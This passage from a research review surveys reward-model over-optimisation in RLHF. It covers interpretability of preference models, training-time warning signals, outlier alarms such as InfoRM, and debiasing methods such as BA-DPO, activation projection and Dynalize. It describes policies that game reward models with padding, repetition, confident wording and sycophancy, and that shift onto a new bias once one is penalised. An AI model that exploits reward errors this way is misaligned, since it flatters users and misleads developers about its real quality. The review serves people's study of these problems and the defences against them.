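### Looking inside a preference model

Counterfactual tests show that a score changed but not what inside the reward model changed it. A sparse autoencoder can help identify the cause. It is a second network that represents the reward model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. Many of the features in this set correspond to something recognisable, such as an apology or a web address, and researchers can delete one to see how the score changes.

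Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, applied this to a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. They extracted about 32,000 features from each of six layers. Deleting every feature individually would take too long, so they estimated each feature's effect with a faster approximation and then deleted the 300 that seemed most important, one at a time.

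Some features lowered the reward for "I don't know", repeated text and web addresses. Deleting the "I don't know" feature raised one response's score from 4.79 to 6.02. Other features raised the reward for thanking the user or admitting a mistake. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to an answer about the capital of France raised its score.

These features don't fit a general preference for predictable text. Repeated text is highly predictable, yet it lowered the reward, and the stock phrases "I don't know" and "No problem!" had opposite effects. At least one feature has a simpler explanation in the preference data. A commenter on the post counted 940 comparisons in which only the losing response contained "https://" and 199 in which only the winning one did.

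The evidence is limited because the model was weak even by 2024 standards and the researchers studied only the 2,000 comparisons with the largest score gaps. Deleting the features they found often accounted for only part of a difference in score. Another commenter asked whether the method works better than reading high-scoring examples and editing them to test a guess, and the post doesn't include that comparison. Wang and colleagues also had less success with sparse autoencoders than with their search.

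If a typicality test showed that a reward model favoured the predictable versions, researchers could use interpretability to check whether one feature responds to predictability in general or many features respond to particular phrases. Comparing the features active in each version would also reveal accidental differences between the versions, such as a missing full stop.

### Warning signs during training

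Once training begins, developers can watch several signals, but each has a blind spot.

| Signal | Warning sign | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reward compared with fresh ratings | Reward rises while ratings level off or fall | Errors that the new raters share |
| KL divergence from the reference model | It grows quickly with little gain in ratings | Whether text is becoming bland or strange |
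| Entropy | It falls sharply on open-ended prompts | Whether the lost responses were good |
| Variety among repeated samples | Responses to the same prompt become alike | A word or plot that recurs across different prompts |
| Response length | It changes steadily without better ratings | Errors that don't affect length |
| Log-likelihood under an outside base model | It keeps rising or falling after ratings peak | Errors of fact or judgement in ordinary wording |

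Fresh ratings are the only signal in the table that measures quality directly. They should come from a different source than the training labels, because a judge that supplied the labels can miss a decline in quality, as the single GPT-4 judge did in AlpacaFarm. Fresh ratings are also expensive, since reliably detecting a fall in win rate from 60% to 55% takes about 1,500 comparisons at each of two checkpoints. Developers could therefore track the automatic signals continuously and collect more ratings when one of them moves sharply.

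To measure variety, it helps to sample each prompt in a fixed set repeatedly at every checkpoint. Comparing responses across prompts is just as important, because a policy that puts "galactic" in every story might still write several different stories for each prompt.

### Detecting outliers with InfoRM

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, proposed a more specialised way to detect over-optimisation. Their reward model compresses each response into a short list of numbers and computes the score from that list alone. During the reward model's training, a penalty limits information in the list that doesn't help predict which response raters chose. They found that over-optimised responses tended to lie far from the SFT model's responses in this compressed space.

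Their first detection method, the Cluster Separation Index, groups the policy's responses into clusters. It multiplies the number of responses in each cluster by the distance from the cluster's centre to the nearest SFT response, then adds up the results. If 100 responses form one cluster at a distance of 0.5, the index is 50. If 10 of them move to a separate cluster at a distance of 8 and the other 90 stay at 0.5, it rises to 125. In one training run with an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high.

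The 2025 version by Miao and colleagues instead tests each response separately, using Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to how much the SFT responses vary in each direction. A shift of 5 units is ordinary where their standard deviation is 10, but extreme where it is 1. The method flags a response if fewer than 1% of SFT responses should lie that far out, assuming they follow a bell curve in every direction. The share of responses flagged serves as the alarm, and it should be about 1% for a policy that hasn't changed.

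Across four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, when a policy trained against an ordinary reward model, the share of responses flagged by the alarm stayed low at first and then rose sharply. The policy's win rates fell late in training. On 15 datasets, the responses that GPT-4 labelled as over-optimised were mostly outliers. Ordinary distance separated them from other responses much less well.

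This evidence consists mainly of plots, which don't show how often the alarm would sound needlessly or miss a real decline. GPT-4 also supplied both the labels and the win rates. Its labelling instructions described excessive caution, answers that miss the user's intent and repetitive text, so the results are weak evidence about subtler failures such as flattery. A stricter test would use a gold reward model and check whether the alarm sounds before the gold score peaks. The 2024 paper acknowledges that its alarm responds with some delay.

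Using outliers to detect over-optimisation doesn't work in an ordinary reward model's internal space, because outliers there are often harmless. Developers who use an ordinary reward model can still train InfoRM alongside it as a monitor, as the researchers did to track their own runs with such models.

An outlier alarm is poorly suited to detecting typicality bias. If a policy told the same ordinary joke every time, its outputs could stay in the middle of the SFT responses and the alarm wouldn't go off. InfoRM's compression wouldn't necessarily remove the bias either, because it is designed to keep information that helps predict raters' choices, which would include predictability if raters favour predictable text.

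## Which remedies work, and at what cost?

Developers can reduce a reward model's bias toward length, jargon or confident wording, often with little loss of accuracy on standard benchmarks. But the policy may then exploit a different error in the reward model. Researchers have also tested most remedies only on simpler biases, such as those toward length and formatting. These remedies would be harder to apply to typicality bias, because predictable text is often better.

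### Repairing the preference data

A reward model may learn to favour jargon because responses with jargon win more often in its training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to undo this by adding comparisons in which the response with jargon loses. They took pairs from the Skywork preference data where neither response had jargon, and used GPT-4o to add it to the losing response. They then fine-tuned reward models on a mix of these new pairs and ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena.

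Across five features, reward models disagreed with the human majority on an average of 32.5% of pairs, down from 39.4%. The average gap between how often reward models and people chose the version with more of the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

These averages include some failures. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Before the repair, the reward models chose lists about as often as people did and flattery slightly less often, so there was no excess preference to remove. Developers should therefore measure people's preferences first, and add such pairs only for features that the reward model overrates.

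The same method could address typicality if a language model reworded losing responses to make them more predictable. However, GPT-4o rewrote only the losing responses, so a reward model could fit the new pairs partly by penalising GPT-4o's style. If the aim were to correct a preference for familiar text, this side effect could be mistaken for success. Rewriting the winning responses too would help avoid this.

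*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) leaves the data unchanged but changes what the policy learns from it. For each annotator, the method adds a number to DPO that measures how strongly that annotator favours a declared feature, such as being the longer response. If the number is 0.8 and two responses are equally good, the model predicts that the annotator will choose the longer one 69% of the time. The method then does not treat a 69% win rate for longer responses as evidence about their quality.

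To test BA-DPO on a known bias, the researchers added signatures to chat responses and simulated 60 annotators who tended to favour certain names. Ordinary DPO raised the probability of signing with a favoured kind of name from about 50% to 96–99%. BA-DPO removed 81–95% of that shift, with no loss of quality according to a separate reward model. With 227 real annotators, DPO made a 0.5-billion-parameter model's answers 96 tokens longer, and BA-DPO removed about half of that increase.

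Votes alone can't show how much of a shared preference is bias. If all annotators tend to choose longer responses, either longer responses are better or everyone overrates them, and the votes would look the same in both cases. Ferrara and colleagues prove that votes reveal only how annotators' biases differ from one another. Their method therefore relies on an assumption about the shared bias, and by default the policy shows the favoured feature about as often as the reference model does.

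The HelpSteer regression has the same problem with typicality. BA-DPO can handle continuous features, so a developer could choose average log-likelihood as the feature to correct. Ideally, the policy would then keep the reference model's balance of predictable and unusual wording. But it would learn nothing from raters who preferred predictable text because it was clearer.

### Editing a trained reward model

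Retraining a reward model for every new error is expensive, so several teams edit the finished model instead. Fein and colleagues work on the activation, the list of numbers that the network computes for a response just before its last layer turns them into a score. To correct for length, they averaged the activations of padded correct answers and subtracted the average for concise correct answers. Scaled to a length of 1, the difference gives a direction p that represents padding. They then removed this direction from the activation of every response:

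corrected activation = activation − (activation · p) × p.

The dot product measures how far the activation extends along p. Suppose it is 3 for a padded answer and 1 for a concise one, and the last layer adds 0.5 reward points per unit. This direction then gives the padded answer a 1-point advantage, which the projection removes.

In the DeBERTa reward model, which favoured long answers, the length projection cut the correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07. In Skywork-Llama-8B, which penalised padding, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31, as expected if the model had been overcorrected. Other projections reduced the penalty for expressing uncertainty in all five reward models and reduced the effect of an answer's position in three of them. The length projection raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8% when the reward models chose among 64 answers to each maths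 problem.

The combined corrections lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%, although the statistical test was designed only to rule out a loss of 5 points or more. Removing a direction completely can also discard useful information. Fein and colleagues attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence labels to answers and measured how well a reward model's preference for higher confidence correlated with whether it got the question right. Complete removal raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B.

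The projection didn't fix sycophancy, because it couldn't reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without reducing agreement with their right ones or causing other problems. Fein and colleagues expect a preference for particular models' styles to be hard to remove by projection too, because style is entangled with content. A general preference for predictable text could be just as hard to remove. A direction that separates predictable from unpredictable responses would probably also separate coherent from garbled ones, unless researchers built it from pairs of responses of equal quality.

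*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits the weights of the reward model's last layer. If that layer is linear, removing a direction from its weights has exactly the same effect on scores as removing it from the activations. The paper's main addition is a way to choose the edits. The method learns directions for features such as length, confidence and sycophancy, and limits each edit so that accuracy on held-out preferences doesn't fall by more than a set amount. It then applies the edits that seem to matter most for a new dataset, without using preference labels from that dataset.

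Across five reward models, average accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on the hard part of RM-Bench, and from 32.8% to 50.8% on a test where style conflicts with people's preferences. Reward models that simply penalised long or heavily formatted answers would also improve on such tests, so the results from trained policies are more informative. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy averaged 285 words per response when trained against an edited reward model and 331 when trained against the original. Claude Sonnet 5 rated its quality 4.53 out of 10 with the edited model and 4.29 with the original. For a Llama policy, quality was the same with either reward model, but the sycophancy score fell from 0.11 to 0.03 with the edited one. That looks better than Fein and colleagues' result, though a lower sycophancy score doesn't show whether the edited reward model still rewards agreeing with users who are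 right.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* finds the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with length, paragraph breaks, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks or bold text, and fixes each neuron at its median value. The table compares this method with two length corrections on one reward model, FsfairX. In "easy" pairs the better answer also has the more elaborate style, and in "hard" pairs it has the plainer one.

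| Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Fixed penalty per character | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Subtracting the fitted effect of length | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Fixing neurons at their medians | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Subtracting the fitted effect of length mostly reversed the bias, since it lost as much on easy pairs as it gained on hard ones. The neuron edit avoided this trade-off, but largely because it changed very little. The edit was more useful when applied to a smaller reward model that labelled preference data for DPO. A Llama 3 8B policy trained on those labels won 50.1% of AlpacaEval comparisons, up from 47.5% without the edit. This was about the same as with labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. A Gemma 2 policy's win rate fell slightly with the edit.

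### When correcting one error makes another worse

Raters' preferences tend to involve several correlated features, so if a developer stops rewarding one, the policy can often raise its score through another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues demonstrated this with a length penalty in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a Skywork reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens.

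With the strongest length penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens and accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. But the policy's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Both stayed at their starting levels without the penalty, so the penalty caused the changes. Lamparth and colleagues argue that penalising length discourages hedging, and reward models already favour confident wording. Shorter answers may also have lowered accuracy directly, if the policy left out details that had helped it recall the answer.

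Ferrara and colleagues found a similar effect with an existing length correction for DPO. With the correction at its published strength, answers shrank to 138 tokens, but 70% contained Markdown formatting, a higher rate than with ordinary DPO.

A benchmark of fixed responses can't reliably detect this kind of substitution. Lamparth and colleagues prove this by constructing four cases in which the corrected reward model gets identical benchmark results but the policies start from different reference models. Training succeeds in one case, succeeds with a side effect in another, shifts the bias to another feature in a third, and overcorrects in the fourth. The benchmark couldn't distinguish the four cases even if it included the true quality of each response.

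Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published remedies and found that none had enough evidence to show that it removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere. They retested one, a length calibration, on five reward models. Across responses to different prompts, it cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Among responses to the same prompt, however, all four newer reward models then favoured shorter answers, and three had a stronger length bias than before.

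They advise optimising a policy against the corrected reward model, at least with best-of-n sampling, and then measuring the quality, length, confidence and sycophancy of the outputs.

### Subtracting likelihood from the reward

The most direct remedy for typicality bias would be to subtract a multiple of the average log-likelihood from the reward. Suppose the reward is true quality plus α times the average log-likelihood per token, and the developer subtracts c times the same average. If the base and reference models are similar, the exponent on the reference probability in the target policy becomes

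1 + (α − c)/(βT).

If c equals α, the exponent is 1 and the sharpening disappears. But nobody knows α accurately, and the HelpSteer estimate of 0.57 is probably too high. If the true value is 0.2 and the developer sets c to 0.57, the exponent for 200-token responses is 0.96 with β at 0.05, which does little harm, but −0.85 with β at 0.001. With a negative exponent, the policy favours whichever responses of the same true quality are least likely under the reference model.

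The correction could replace one bias with another even if the developer chose c well. A policy can lower the log-likelihood of its outputs by using rarer words, jargon or odd formatting, and reward models already overrate some of these. A preference for predictable text also gives some protection against nonsense, and the correction would remove part of it.

*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses this kind of subtraction for reasoning problems, but only on correct solutions, so wrong or garbled ones get no reward for being unusual. The paper argues theoretically that this can improve both accuracy and variety, whereas an ordinary entropy bonus increases variety but reduces accuracy. The formula subtracts the log-likelihood of the whole solution, so as written it also favours longer solutions. Chat has no equivalent of a correct answer, and a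 developer who used a high reward score instead would be relying on the reward model that needs correcting.

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) tested the opposite, a strong preference for likely text, by adding a bonus for likelihood under the reference model to a reward for following instructions. The bonus was a constant times the exponential of the average log-likelihood per token, and only responses that had earned some reward from the checking program could receive it. The table compares the policy before and after training.

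| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-likelihood per token | −1.50 | −0.68 |
| Response quality score | 3.98 | 1.91 |
| Average length in tokens | 485 | 1,677 |
| Share of two-token sequences that are unique | 71% | 18% |

The policy had learned to write long, repetitive responses, in which most tokens are easy to predict. This shows that a preference for predictable text can cause severe over-optimisation when nothing else in the reward penalises repetition. The researchers built this preference into the reward deliberately, so ordinary reward models may not have one as strong.

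### Distrusting high scores

Some remedies make optimisation more conservative without identifying any particular error. One is to train several reward models and treat their disagreement as a warning. Suppose three reward models score an odd response 2, 2 and 8, and a plain response 3, 3 and 3. The odd response has the higher average, 4 to 3. The plain response scores higher if we use the lowest score, 3 to 2, or subtract half the variance from the average, 3 to 0.

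*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* explains that using the ensemble's lowest score protects the policy as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the response. If they all overrate it, the lowest score is also too high. Fein and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

If a typicality bias is learned from raters, every member of an ensemble trained on those raters' choices would probably share it. Members built on different pretrained models might differ in preferences inherited from pretraining, as Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models do in how they score "freedom" and "love". An ensemble could also make typicality bias worse. Reward models are trained on few examples of unusual text, so their scores for it probably vary more, and penalising disagreement between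 members would then penalise unusual text.

Ensembles also need more memory and computing power. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) therefore aims to estimate uncertainty from a single reward model.

Bounded reward shaping instead passes the score through a curve that flattens out. With the logistic curve from the Bradley-Terry formula, a score of 3 becomes 0.95 and a score of 10 becomes 0.99995, so a glitch that adds 7 points to a good response gains it only 0.05. This limits how much a policy can gain from extreme scoring errors, but it preserves the ranking of responses, so best-of-n sampling would still select the same one. Shaping would also do little about typicality bias, which usually adds a fraction of a point, often where the curve is still steep. Fein and colleagues note more generally that neither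 shaping nor ensembles can single out one unwanted feature and remove it.

### Early stopping and evolving penalties

Early stopping leaves the reward model's errors in place and ends training before they do much damage. Baldo and colleagues compare it with Dynalize, a method that adds penalties as the policy finds new errors to exploit.

Every five training steps, Dynalize gives a large language model 32 of the policy's recent responses, with their scores and marks showing which ones training is about to reinforce. The language model looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour, and can add one new penalty at a time. A smaller model then checks every response against the current list of penalties and subtracts 0.5 points for each habit it finds. Dynalize removes a penalty once none of the sampled responses triggers it.

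| Training method | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Stories, best | Stories, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Stopping the ordinary run at its best checkpoint would have scored 0.32 points higher in counselling and 4.1 higher in stories than training to the end. The final policies trained with evolving penalties gained 0.43 and 5.7. Early stopping gives almost three-quarters of the benefit with no extra training compute, but only if the developer has a trustworthy benchmark for finding the peak. Penalties also allow useful training to continue for longer.

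By the end of the counselling run without penalties, over 90% of replies showed at least one of the habits Dynalize had found, and the average reply showed more than four. With penalties, the average was below two. The same language model proposed the penalties and was the main judge for the counselling benchmark, which could have inflated the gain. But two other judges also rated the policy trained with penalties higher. One of them, Kimi K3, scored the final policy 4.06 with penalties and 3.54 without.

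Baldo and colleagues also tried repairing the reward model by supplementing its original 30,000 comparisons with about 15,000 that targeted the habits. Its accuracy barely changed (78.5% before and 78.6% after), and optimising against it still eventually lowered the policy's benchmark scores. Evolving penalties suit this problem better because they can change as the policy moves from one error to the next, so they are also a natural defence against bias substitution.

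Dynalize needs a judge to read every response, and it can only act on a habit once it is visible. A stock opening such as "Okay" is easy to describe, but a slight drift towards more predictable wording is harder to notice in 32 examples, so Dynalize may remove particular clichés while missing the general tendency.

### Rewarding variety

Developers can also reward the policy directly for varied outputs, without correcting the reward model, but variety is often easier to produce than quality. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) warns that a policy facing hard problems could pursue the variety reward instead of the correct answer. Its method therefore caps that reward and gives it only for correct solutions.

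*GARDO* (2025), a method for image generators, gives each image a variety score based on how far it lies from others. It multiplies this score by the image's advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces the image, whereas other methods add the two. If an image has an advantage of 0 and a variety score of 2, adding them would reinforce the image, but multiplying them gives 0. The policy therefore can't benefit from making strange images that are no better than average. Multiplying also avoids having to balance two rewards on different scales.

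Both designs depend on a reliable measure of quality. For mathematics, a program can provide one, and any loss of quality from extra variety shows up as a drop in accuracy. For stories, the usual measure is a reward model or judge that may favour conventional writing, so the loss is much harder to estimate. Of the methods described earlier, the entropy bonus made responses much longer in Xiao and colleagues' experiments, and prompting for many answers at once lowered the average quality of the answers.

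More variety wouldn't necessarily mean less typicality bias, since a policy could write ten different stories that are all clichéd. Rewarding outputs that are improbable under a base model would address the bias more directly, but it has the same risks as subtracting likelihood from the reward.

### Which remedies target typicality bias?

The remedies that target likelihood most directly are for language models used as judges. Tian and colleagues found that judges accept wrong mathematical solutions more readily when the solutions have low perplexity, and they propose a form of reinforcement learning that takes perplexity into account. The 2024 study that reported a likelihood bias in graders of grammar corrections also proposed a way to reduce it. Both remedies are for tasks with fairly clear standards of correctness, which open-ended chat lacks.

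Remedies for scalar reward models have been tested on errors other than favouring predictable wording. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested counterfactual data on length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness, while Ferrara and colleagues tested BA-DPO on names, length and Markdown. The editing methods targeted length, formatting, confidence and similar features. None of these experiments measured whether a remedy reduced the reward for predictable wording at equal quality. Dynalize penalised some stock phrases, but Baldo and colleagues didn't measure likelihood either.

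BA-DPO's test with simulated annotators would be easy to adapt. Researchers could generate votes with a known bias α, train one policy with ordinary DPO and another with log-likelihood declared as the feature, and measure how much of the bias each policy learns. Unlike with human ratings, they would know the true size of the bias in advance. They could then repeat the test with votes that also reward clarity, to see whether the correction removes the bias or just makes the writing worse.
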